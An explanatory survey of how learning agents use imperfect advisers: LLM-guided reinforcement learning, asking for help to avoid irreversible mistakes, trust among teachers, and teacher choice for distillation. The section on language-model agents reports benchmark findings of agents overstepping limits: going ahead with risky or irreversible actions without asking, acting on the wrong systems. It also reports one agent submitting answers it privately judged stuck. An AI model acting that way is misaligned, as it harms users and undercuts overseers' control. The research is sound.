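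The system also checks each answer against the learner's own value estimates before acting on it. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of the answers, the check let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and 65% of the correct ones. Switching the check off slightly raised the agent's scores. A beginner needs advice because its value estimates are poor, which also makes them unreliable for judging that advice.

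Other systems limit how long or how strongly the adviser can influence the agent. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) trains the agent to favour suggestions from a model that can interpret images, but only until a fixed step. This is simple, but the right step to stop at depends on how fast the agent learns. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adviser's influence fades as the agent's policy improves beyond the advice.

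*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a language model's advice more influence when the model is more confident, and estimates that confidence by running the model eight times per action. Its agent needed 7,286 steps of practice, compared with 49,147 without guidance. The method depends on well-calibrated confidence, and Shihab and colleagues warn that a language model's confidence often has little to do with whether it is right. Asking the model again may not help, because it tends to repeat the same mistake.

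Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, avoid repeated questions by having a language model write a short program of rules before training, such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up". In their main task, an agent must find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and fetch a box from the next room, and it receives a reward only at the end. To test how the agent copes when parts of the program are bad, they took a program that solved the task, replaced one or two of its eight skills with random actions, and compared two ways of using the altered program.

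The first method trained the agent's Q-values on the program's successful runs. The agent at first reproduced the program's behaviour, but its score fell to near zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps because new updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the missing skill. With one bad skill, its score had recovered to only between 0.4 and 0.7 after 2 million steps.

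The second was to learn which situations tend to lead to success. Kadkol and Wong trained a clone of the program, let it act, and fitted a value V to each situation from the rewards that followed. They then set the agent's starting estimate for every action in a situation to V, so it began with no preference between actions. For a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, this is equivalent to potential shaping with V as the potential, by Wiewiora's result. The agent never collapsed, and with most of the single bad skills it reached a score of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. When the bad skill was finding the box, it reached that score only near the end of training. An agent without help scored close to zero throughout.

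Both agents also followed the program on some of their exploratory steps. Kadkol and Wong did not test the effect of this guidance alone, so the comparison with the unaided agent does not show how much of the gain came from the starting values. The faulty skills took random actions, which sometimes succeed by luck, so a program that consistently walked away from the box would be a harder test.

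## When should an agent ask for help?

An agent that can try an action and observe the result will eventually correct most bad advice, but not if the action causes permanent damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

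No rule lets an agent reliably avoid Hell on its own. An agent that always picks the left-hand action fails whenever Hell is on the left, and one that tosses a coin fails half the time. Ordinary exploration is worse. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that agents that keep trying actions at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that every mistake can be undone, or that the agent restarts after each attempt. Others compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that measure, an agent permanently trapped where all actions are equally bad performs perfectly.

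Small risks matter too, because they accumulate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of surviving the whole task. With a 0.1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the agent must keep the risk near 0.001% per step.

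A mentor can supply knowledge the agent lacks, but an agent that asks for help at every step is no use. Researchers have found three ways for an agent to stay safe while asking less and less often.

### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. It works like this:

1. The imitator starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
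2. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

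Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction with three policies on its list. With invented numbers:

| Policy | Weight | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If α is 0.2, the robot drops policy C, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. It then turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If α is 0.05, it keeps C, so the probabilities of turning left and right both fall to 0.1 and it asks with probability 0.8. It never goes straight on without asking in either case, because policy A never goes straight on.

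Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, w the demonstrator's prior weight, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum stays finite over infinitely many steps, so questions must become rare. The demonstrator's real policy also provably stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action itself than the demonstrator would be. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator therefore remain unlikely under the imitator, though the proven limit on their probability falls slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

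They tested the method on an invented travel agency with three clients, who leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The list had about 530,000 policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on about 4% of those steps.

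The theorem gives a far looser bound than this. If the policies start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps. The theorem guarantees that questions will become rare but gives no useful estimate of when. It also requires the demonstrator's exact policy to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic for a real demonstrator.

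### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can end up better than its adviser. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. Kosoy calls such an adviser "ε-sane".

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the adviser act and updates its probabilities based on the adviser's choice. It discards hypotheses that become too unlikely.

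Suppose four aisles lead from a junction. Three are safe and worth 10, 6 and 2 points, and the fourth ends at an unguarded ramp. An adviser who picks at random among the safe aisles earns 6 points on average. The agent learns from the adviser which aisles are safe and from its own experience where they lead, so it can settle on the aisle worth 10.

Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. The bound on total regret against the best policy grows as the 3/4 power of this number, and the bound on delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If an agent looks 16 times as far ahead, its regret bound is therefore 8 times as large and its delegation bound twice as large. Both bounds also grow roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses.

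### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A robot with a camera never sees the same state twice, and updating probabilities over every possible world soon becomes impractical. Plaut and colleagues replace the list of worlds with a measure of distance between states. They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that if the mentor's action was right in one state, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.

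This assumption is not enough by itself. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues divide a line of states into many short sections, each with its own right action, so that asking for help in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of only 0.0025% on average. But a robot that has asked in only a few sections guesses wrong half the time, so its chance of surviving all million steps is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

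The robot therefore also needs to know that the mentor follows one of a family of fairly simple policies. When there are two actions, the usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the family contains every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is finite and the states are random enough not to concentrate on the hardest cases, the mentor's answers in some states help to predict its answers in others. If the family is simple by a stricter measure, the states don't need to be random.

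The 2025 paper builds the final guarantee in three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps and states that vary in one dimension, with L = 1 and without constants and logarithms:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Standard algorithms learn to predict the mentor's action if they hear the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run one of these but ask at random on only about 3.2% of steps, or 31,600 times. The robot then disagrees with the mentor about 32 times in total.
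2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Before taking the predicted action, the robot looks for a past question in which the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is more than 0.001 away, it asks and does what the mentor would do. Each remaining mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, so 32 of them add at most about 3.2%.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** The robot can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor would, or by acting worse in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm always keeps the total added risk below R, these losses are at most T × R and R over T steps. The regret is therefore at most about 3.2% of a million points.

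As the task gets longer, the added risk in step 2 falls towards zero, and so do the average regret and the share of steps with questions. For states with n dimensions, total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is always slower than T, but with many dimensions the difference is tiny:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | How much longer the task must be to halve the rate of asking |
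|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4 million times |
| 100 | 934,000 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

The robot has to cover the space with past questions. If it asks one every 10 centimetres, it needs 10 questions for a line one metre long, 100 for a square metre and 10 billion for a ten-dimensional space of the same width. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recordings made before training could remove the need for many of these questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

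The three approaches make different demands:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Unlimited; the whole history counts | A finite number | Infinitely many, with distances between them |
| What the learner must have | A list that includes the demonstrator's policy | A finite list that includes the real world and adviser; the reward in each state | A family of simple policies that includes the mentor's |
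| Computation | Possible in principle if every listed policy runs quickly | Feasible for short lists | Expensive, and needs exact distances |
| Quality of the mentor | Any, but the learner copies the faults | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Any, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor |
| Can the learner surpass the mentor? | No, it aims to match | Yes | Not guaranteed |

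Kosoy's agent can surpass its adviser because it uses a reward, whereas the other two learn only from the mentor's choices.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

All three guarantees depend on a careful mentor. Kosoy's agent treats every action that the adviser might take as safe, so the proof fails if the adviser enters even one trap. Under the other two methods, a learner that matches a mentor with a 0.1% risk of ruin per step has the same 37% chance as the mentor of surviving 1,000 steps. With local generalisation, the learner may also repeat one wrong answer in every similar state. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows for "corrupt" states in which the agent can no longer trust the adviser or the reward signal.

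An agent can ask for help at the right moment and still make a mistake because the answer is wrong. In January 2026, a self-driving Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

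The proofs also assume that the mentor answers at once, before the world changes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, sometimes asking a person to confirm that it was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

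A rule for asking for help that works for one car can fail for a fleet, because an unfamiliar event makes many cars ask at the same time. If the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front. A robot in a warehouse may be able to stop and wait safely, but a car that stops at a junction can block traffic.

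Without a mentor, the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it could learn caution from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as people do after food poisoning, though their model does not cover this.

### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

A language-model agent usually decides for itself whether to question its user, without any explicit measure of doubt. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent could fill only by asking. For example, one required a count of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another model played the human and answered only questions about one of the gaps.

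The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask:

| Model | Database: told / had to ask | Gaps found | Programming: told / had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 14% | 67% / 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 23% | 67% / 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 59% | 85% / 5% | 36% |
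| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 61% | 69% / 9% | 35% |

Success fell so far partly because an agent had to fill every gap. If the chances are independent, an agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find four out of four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also chose tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the drop would be smaller in ordinary work. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

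Detecting doubt and acting on it seem to be separate skills. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, and in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Training can improve both. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Even without the final reward, any question with more than a 25% chance of being useful was worth asking. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. About 84% of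 its decisions on whether to ask were correct.

Even an agent that has all the facts may need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of short scenarios meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether a file would be moved to the bin or permanently deleted. When the action was irreversible, the models chose to go ahead less often, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some pairs accidentally differed in other ways too, so these figures are rough.

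All ten models asked less often when they had tools to do the task themselves than when they judged an action that someone else proposed. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the instructions mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. But Pochampally cites a similar 2025 result from Tang and colleagues, whose agents carried out risky actions even though they recognised such commands as dangerous when asked directly.

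Agents that manage computer systems seem to pay little attention to how much damage they could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clear the instructions were in 69 families of system-management tasks. Agents often acted on the wrong target when the instruction was ambiguous, and hints about the scale of possible damage had only a weak effect.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that asking for clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to stop them from breaking constraints. Explicit rules may help more when agents must decide whether they need permission. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time.

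## How can a learner tell which teacher to trust?

An agent that knows when to ask for help may still have to choose whom to ask. If the warehouse robot can watch ten drivers, some will be better than others, and there may be no record of which. Animals and people face the same choice whenever they learn by watching.

### Rules for copying

Copying spares an animal the effort and danger of finding everything out for itself. But it helps only if the animal follows some rules about when and whom to copy, as van Leeuwen and Call (2016) note in *Conservatism and "copy-if-better" in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. In 2004 the biologist Kevin Laland named these rules *social learning strategies*. "Copy when uncertain" is a rule about when to copy, while "copy successful individuals" and "copy the majority" are rules about whom to copy. Researchers have documented at least 26 of these strategies,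 according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025), which argues that simple learning from rewards can explain several of the main ones.

Theorists had mostly expected the best strategy to mix copying with trial and error. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues tested this in *Why Copy Others?* (2010) with a computer tournament. Each entrant submitted a strategy for simulated individuals choosing among many behaviours with unknown and changing payoffs. On each turn, an individual could try a new behaviour, observe another individual's behaviour, or perform a known behaviour and collect its payoff. Individuals with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

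The winning entry, "discountmachine", learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to information as it aged. Copying did well even when trying things out carried no greater penalty. *Why Copy Others?* explains that individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out the bad ones for anyone watching.

Suppose ten behaviours have payoffs of 1 to 10, and each individual knows three of them, chosen at random, and performs the best of the three. Copying a random individual then yields 8.25 on average, compared with 5.5 for trying a behaviour at random. The learner gets this benefit without knowing who is good, because each individual has already filtered out the worse behaviours it knows.

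*How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (2011), a follow-up by the same group, reported that the best strategies relied on copying even in fast-changing environments. Real people copy less than these strategies do. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* cites several laboratory studies in which people copied less than would have benefited them. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes a quiz experiment in which 155 of 225 participants copied on fewer than ten of the 100 questions. Yet among participants who could see others' success, those who copied more tended to score higher.

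Copying the most successful teacher works well when success is easy to see and mostly due to skill. Suppose aisle A always takes six minutes, while aisle B takes four minutes on half of trips and ten on the other half, an average of seven. On most days the fastest driver will have used aisle B, so a robot that copies the fastest driver will choose the aisle that is slower on average. If the drivers have settled on aisle A through long experience, a robot that copies the majority will choose the faster one.

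Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, simulated populations that mixed copiers with individuals who learned for themselves. Populations whose copiers followed the most successful individual adapted faster after a change in the environment. But when rewards were noisy, populations whose copiers followed the majority received more reward in the long run.

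Agreement among teachers can also mislead a learner whose situation differs from theirs. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* points out that a learner choosing between two options should follow the minority if it knows that the best option for it is not the best one for the demonstrators. For instance, a narrow aisle that every forklift driver avoids may be the best route for a small robot.

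Copying also depends on some agents continuing to explore. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) used reinforcement learning to find a copying rule for a group of 100 simulated agents, each of which could see three others at a time. The learned rule was at first to copy the majority, and later to copy the best performer. Under the final rule, an agent copied the best performer only if that performer was doing better than itself, and otherwise searched at random. Random search rarely helped the agent doing it, but it gave the others new solutions to copy. The final rule earned an average payoff of 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 standard rules.

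### Inferring success from behaviour

Learners can copy the successful only if they can tell who is succeeding. Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, tested whether people can work this out without seeing each other's rewards. They had 682 people play an online game, alone or in groups of up to six. Players steered markers around a screen in search of an invisible, moving region that earned points. Everyone could see where the others were going, but saw only their own score.

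Players moved about half as fast when they were scoring, which gave the others a clue. Suppose a player is in the scoring region 15% of the time, and stops on 80% of occasions there but only 4% elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player who has stopped is scoring is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.04) ≈ 78%

In the second half of the game, people playing alone scored for 17% of the time and people in groups of six for 23%. Hawkins and colleagues also simulated players that copied someone at random or moved towards the middle of the group, and these scored for less than 20% of the time in groups of up to six. Only simulated players that inferred who was scoring could account for the gain people got from playing in groups.

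That evidence is indirect, so a second experiment had 28 people play alongside four computer-controlled players. Participants headed for players who had stopped, but only if they weren't scoring at the time. In a third experiment, the controls were different and successful players tended to spin on the spot. Larger groups still did better, although their advantage seemed smaller when scores were noisier. People settled for lower scores under noise, so a spinning player was weaker evidence of a good place.

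Treating lingering as a sign of success worked because every player wanted the same points. In a warehouse, people may linger for reasons unrelated to the robot's task, such as getting coffee, so a robot that makes the same inference may learn to stop in the wrong places.

### Keeping score of advisers

A learner that can see how each adviser's suggestion turned out does not need to guess. *Prediction with expert advice* is the branch of learning theory that studies how to use such a record. Its best-known algorithm is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997:

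1. Give each of N advisers a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an adviser with probability proportional to the weights, and follow that adviser's suggestion.
3. Observe the loss of every adviser's suggestion, from 0 for a perfect one to 1 for the worst possible.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly the learner reacts.

If the learner knows that there will be T rounds, it can set η to √(8 ln N / T). Its regret, here meaning its expected total loss minus that of the best single adviser, is then at most

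√((T/2) × ln N)

With 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's expected total loss exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34 points. If the best adviser loses 100 points, Hedge's expected loss is at most about 134.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights. The sum can't fall below the best adviser's weight, which is exp(−η × L) if that adviser's total loss is L. But whenever the learner expects to lose a lot in a round, much of the weight must be on advisers who did badly, so the sum shrinks. Comparing the two gives

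regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the learner slow to drop bad advisers, which raises the first term, but a large η makes it overreact to bad luck, which raises the second. In the example, the best η is about 0.136, and each term is about 17. At that value, an adviser who has lost 10 points more than another has about a quarter of the other's weight, and one who has lost 50 points more has about a thousandth.

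The bound grows slowly with the number of advisers. Going from ten advisers to a hundred raises it from 34 to 48. Over 100,000 rounds with ten advisers, the bound is about 339, or 0.0034 per round.

Hedge requires no assumptions about the advisers, who may be foolish or even conspiring against the learner. This depends on the random choice in step 2. If an opponent could predict which of ten advisers the learner would follow, it could make that adviser wrong and the others right in every round. The learner would lose all 1,000 rounds, while the best adviser would lose at most 100, because the ten advisers share the 1,000 losses. Against Hedge, the opponent knows the weights but not the random choice, so the limit of about 134 still holds.

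The guarantee requires the learner to see every adviser's loss. If the robot follows one driver's route, it may never find out how long the other nine would have taken. A related algorithm, Exp3, uses only the loss of the adviser it followed, and its bound is √(2TN ln N), or about 215 in the same example. If the robot never sees any losses, the weights never change and it does no better than picking an adviser at random.

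A learner that does nearly as well as the best adviser can still do badly if all the advisers are bad. If the best of them is wrong 600 times in 1,000, Hedge may be wrong 634 times. The best single adviser can also be a poor standard even when good advice is available. Suppose one driver is always right at the loading dock and always wrong in the packing area, and another is the reverse. If the robot spends half its time in each place, each driver would lose 500 points in 1,000 rounds. Hedge's loss is guaranteed to be at most about 519, but a robot that switched between the drivers at the right moments would lose nothing.

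### Teachers with different strengths

Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, designed a learner that switches between mentors from state to state. It watches where each mentor goes, but does not see the mentors' actions or rewards. It knows how much reward every state is worth to itself, so it can judge a mentor's moves by its own goals. It estimates the value of each state as

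V(s) = R(s) + γ × max(best expected next value from its own actions, best expected next value from any mentor's usual move)

where R(s) is its reward in the state and γ is the discount factor. If a mentor often passes through a junction on the way to somewhere valuable, the value of that junction rises, and the learner explores in that direction.

A mentor whom the learner has rarely seen in a state could mislead it, so the learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before it trusts the mentor over its own experience. With invented numbers for one junction:

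| Source of the estimate | Estimated value | Penalty | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor A, seen here twice | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Mentor B, seen here 50 times | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Learner's own best action | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The learner picks mentor A because A has the highest estimate, but A's cautious value is below the learner's own, so the learner falls back on its own experience. Mentor B would have passed this test. Price and Boutilier acknowledge this flaw, which they accepted to keep the method simple.

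Tests of the method used small simulated mazes. In one, two mentors travelled between different places, and neither covered the learner's whole route. The learner combined part of each mentor's route with its own exploration and learned much faster than without mentors. Another maze had high rewards that no agent could reach. Without the penalty, learners consistently got stuck beside these rewards because they calculated that a mentor's unseen move might lead there. The penalty let them escape.

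The method assumes that the learner can make the same moves as its mentors. A robot that watches a mentor squeeze through a gap may keep returning to the gap even though the robot is too big to fit. Price and Boutilier therefore add a check so that the learner ignores a mentor's move once it is fairly sure that none of its own actions has the same effect.

A learner can also judge teachers by how much it has improved with each. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, used this measure for a simulated robot arm that had to learn to throw a ball and to place it at a given angle. One teacher could throw and two could place, but the robot misread part of one placing teacher's movements. With each teacher, the robot could either copy the movements or try to reach the same result in its own way. It could also practise alone, which made seven options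 in total.

After each attempt at a goal, the robot measured how much closer it could now get. It kept a separate record for each option and each region of possible goals, and calculated

interest = average recent progress / cost

The robot calculated each option's interest by dividing the recent improvement in its aim by a penalty, which was 2 for asking a teacher and 1 for practising alone. If a teacher's demonstrations had improved its aim by 10 centimetres and practice by 6, practice was the better choice, with an interest of 6 against 5. The robot usually favoured options with high interest, but 5% of the time it picked one at random in case its records were out of date.

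Across 8,000 movements, the robot made smaller errors on average than any robot that used a single option throughout. It seldom copied the movements of the teacher it misread, but it tried to reach that teacher's results as often as the other placing teacher's. It practised alone more and more as it improved.

A learner's recent progress with a teacher is a different measure from the teacher's skill, because even an excellent teacher brings no progress if the learner can't follow the demonstrations or has already mastered what they show. Developers face the same problem when they choose a model to distil from. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) describes later robots that apply the progress measure to tasks made of several steps, and choose what to ask as well as whom.

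### Estimating skill from recordings alone

Many collections of demonstrations come from dozens of people of unknown ability and include no rewards. A learner that has only these recordings cannot practise either. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that such a learner can still use information about who made each recording. Their method, ILEED, estimates the best policy and each demonstrator's skill at the same time.

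Let ρ be a demonstrator's skill in a state, from 0 to 1. When there is a fixed set of k actions, ILEED assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a with probability

ρ × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / k

where π* is the best policy. A demonstrator with a skill of 1 follows π* exactly, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. Training adjusts the policy and the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every skill is fixed at 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

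Suppose a junction has four exits and only one is correct. A driver with a skill of 0.8 takes the correct exit with probability 0.85 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. For a driver with a skill of 0.2, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Now suppose one skilled driver goes left and two unskilled drivers go right. The probability of these choices is 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.034 if left is correct and 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008 if right is correct. The evidence favours left by about four to one, even though most of the drivers went right.

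ILEED estimates each driver's skill from consistency. Under its assumptions, a good driver does much the same thing each time in similar states and agrees with other good drivers, while a bad driver's choices vary widely.

ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. When a robot arm had to put a square nut on a rod, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% over seven combinations of human demonstrators, compared with 61.6% for the strongest competing form of cloning. When Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings, ILEED ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves, though its estimates were close together, from 0.921 to 0.933.

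Most of these results used a single skill for each demonstrator, because letting it vary between states did not improve performance. Varying skill mattered only in the last experiment, where three simulated demonstrators each specialised in one of three small tasks. Outside their speciality, they acted well with a set probability and at random otherwise:

| Chance of acting well outside speciality | Best demonstrator's score | ILEED's score |
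|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learner beat every demonstrator when they had clearly different strengths, and did slightly worse than the best one when they were all good.

ILEED's weakness is that it assumes bad demonstrators act at random. If most drivers cut the same corner in the same way, their error is as consistent as skilled driving, and ILEED may mistake it for the best policy.

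Pan, Lu and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026). In their model, every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. The learner trains a network to guess which demonstrator made each recorded step. Suppose drivers A and B recorded the same number of steps, and 90% of A's are good but only 10% of B's. A good step then has a 90% chance of being A's, and a bad step has a 10% chance, so the network's guesses separate good steps from bad ones. If both drivers were good half the time, every guess would be 50%, so the method works only when the demonstrators differ in skill.

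In practice the learner does not know these proportions, so it begins with random estimates. It uses them to label the steps, re-estimates the proportions from the labels, and repeats. If it estimates that everyone is about equally skilled, it starts again.

Even then, the recordings are equally consistent with B being the good driver and everything labelled "good" being bad. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in human preferences. Here the model leaves only two possibilities, so a very small amount of trusted information can decide between them. Pan and colleagues had an expert check five of the labels and reversed every label if most of the five were wrong.

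In the experiments, one expert check worked about as well as five, since more than 99% of the labels were usually on the right side of the divide. One check is riskier when all the demonstrators are poor. In the hardest task, about 86% of the initial labels were correct. If the expert checks steps at random, a single check would lead to the wrong conclusion 14% of the time, and a majority of five about 2%.

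After labelling the recordings, the learner practises in simulation, without the true reward. It earns more for steps that resemble the good ones, and it keeps revising the labels as it goes. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies that walk, run or swim. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were good. The rewards were:

| Simulated body | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues | Adversarial imitation, good steps only |
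|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The last column shows how well generative adversarial imitation learning performed with all the bad steps removed beforehand. The new method came fairly close to that result even though nine-tenths of its data were bad.

While it practises, however, the learner treats a fixed share of the recorded steps as good, and Pan and colleagues helped it by setting this share to the true figure. In the ant task, where the true share was 10%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,663 when they set it to 15%, and to 1,757 at 20%. Setting it to 5% made almost no difference, so a developer who doesn't know the true share is safer guessing low.

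The data also matched the model unusually well. In each task, all the good steps came from one fully trained program and all the bad ones from an early version of the same program. Human drivers, however, each have their own bad habits, and a habit unique to one driver will identify that driver whether the habit is good or bad.

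## Does a better teacher make a better student?

A learner may learn more from a weaker teacher than from the most skilled one. In on-policy distillation, for example, one student improved with a small teacher but not with a larger, slightly stronger one. This also happens in the simpler method of fine-tuning a small model on answers that a larger model has written.

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 teachers from five families of models. The teachers wrote answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and each student, a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on one teacher's answers. The teachers' accuracy barely predicted how well their students did, with a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The most accurate teacher had 70 billion parameters, and its student scored 44.5%, which was 7.7 points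 below the best student. When all the teachers used the same sampling temperature, the teacher with the best student had only 3 billion parameters. Removing the teachers' wrong answers from the training data made little difference.

### Scoring a teacher before training

Training a student on every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so Panigrahi and colleagues designed GRACE, a score that needs only a small sample of each teacher's answers. GRACE uses the student's *gradients*. The gradient for an answer is the change to the student's weights that would most quickly make that answer more probable, and it has both a direction and a size.

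1. The teacher answers 512 problems four times each.
2. A program computes the student's gradient for every answer, compresses it to 512 numbers and adjusts for the answer's length.
3. It splits the problems into ten groups and sets one aside. From the other nine, it works out the share λⱼ of the pushes that lie along each direction j.
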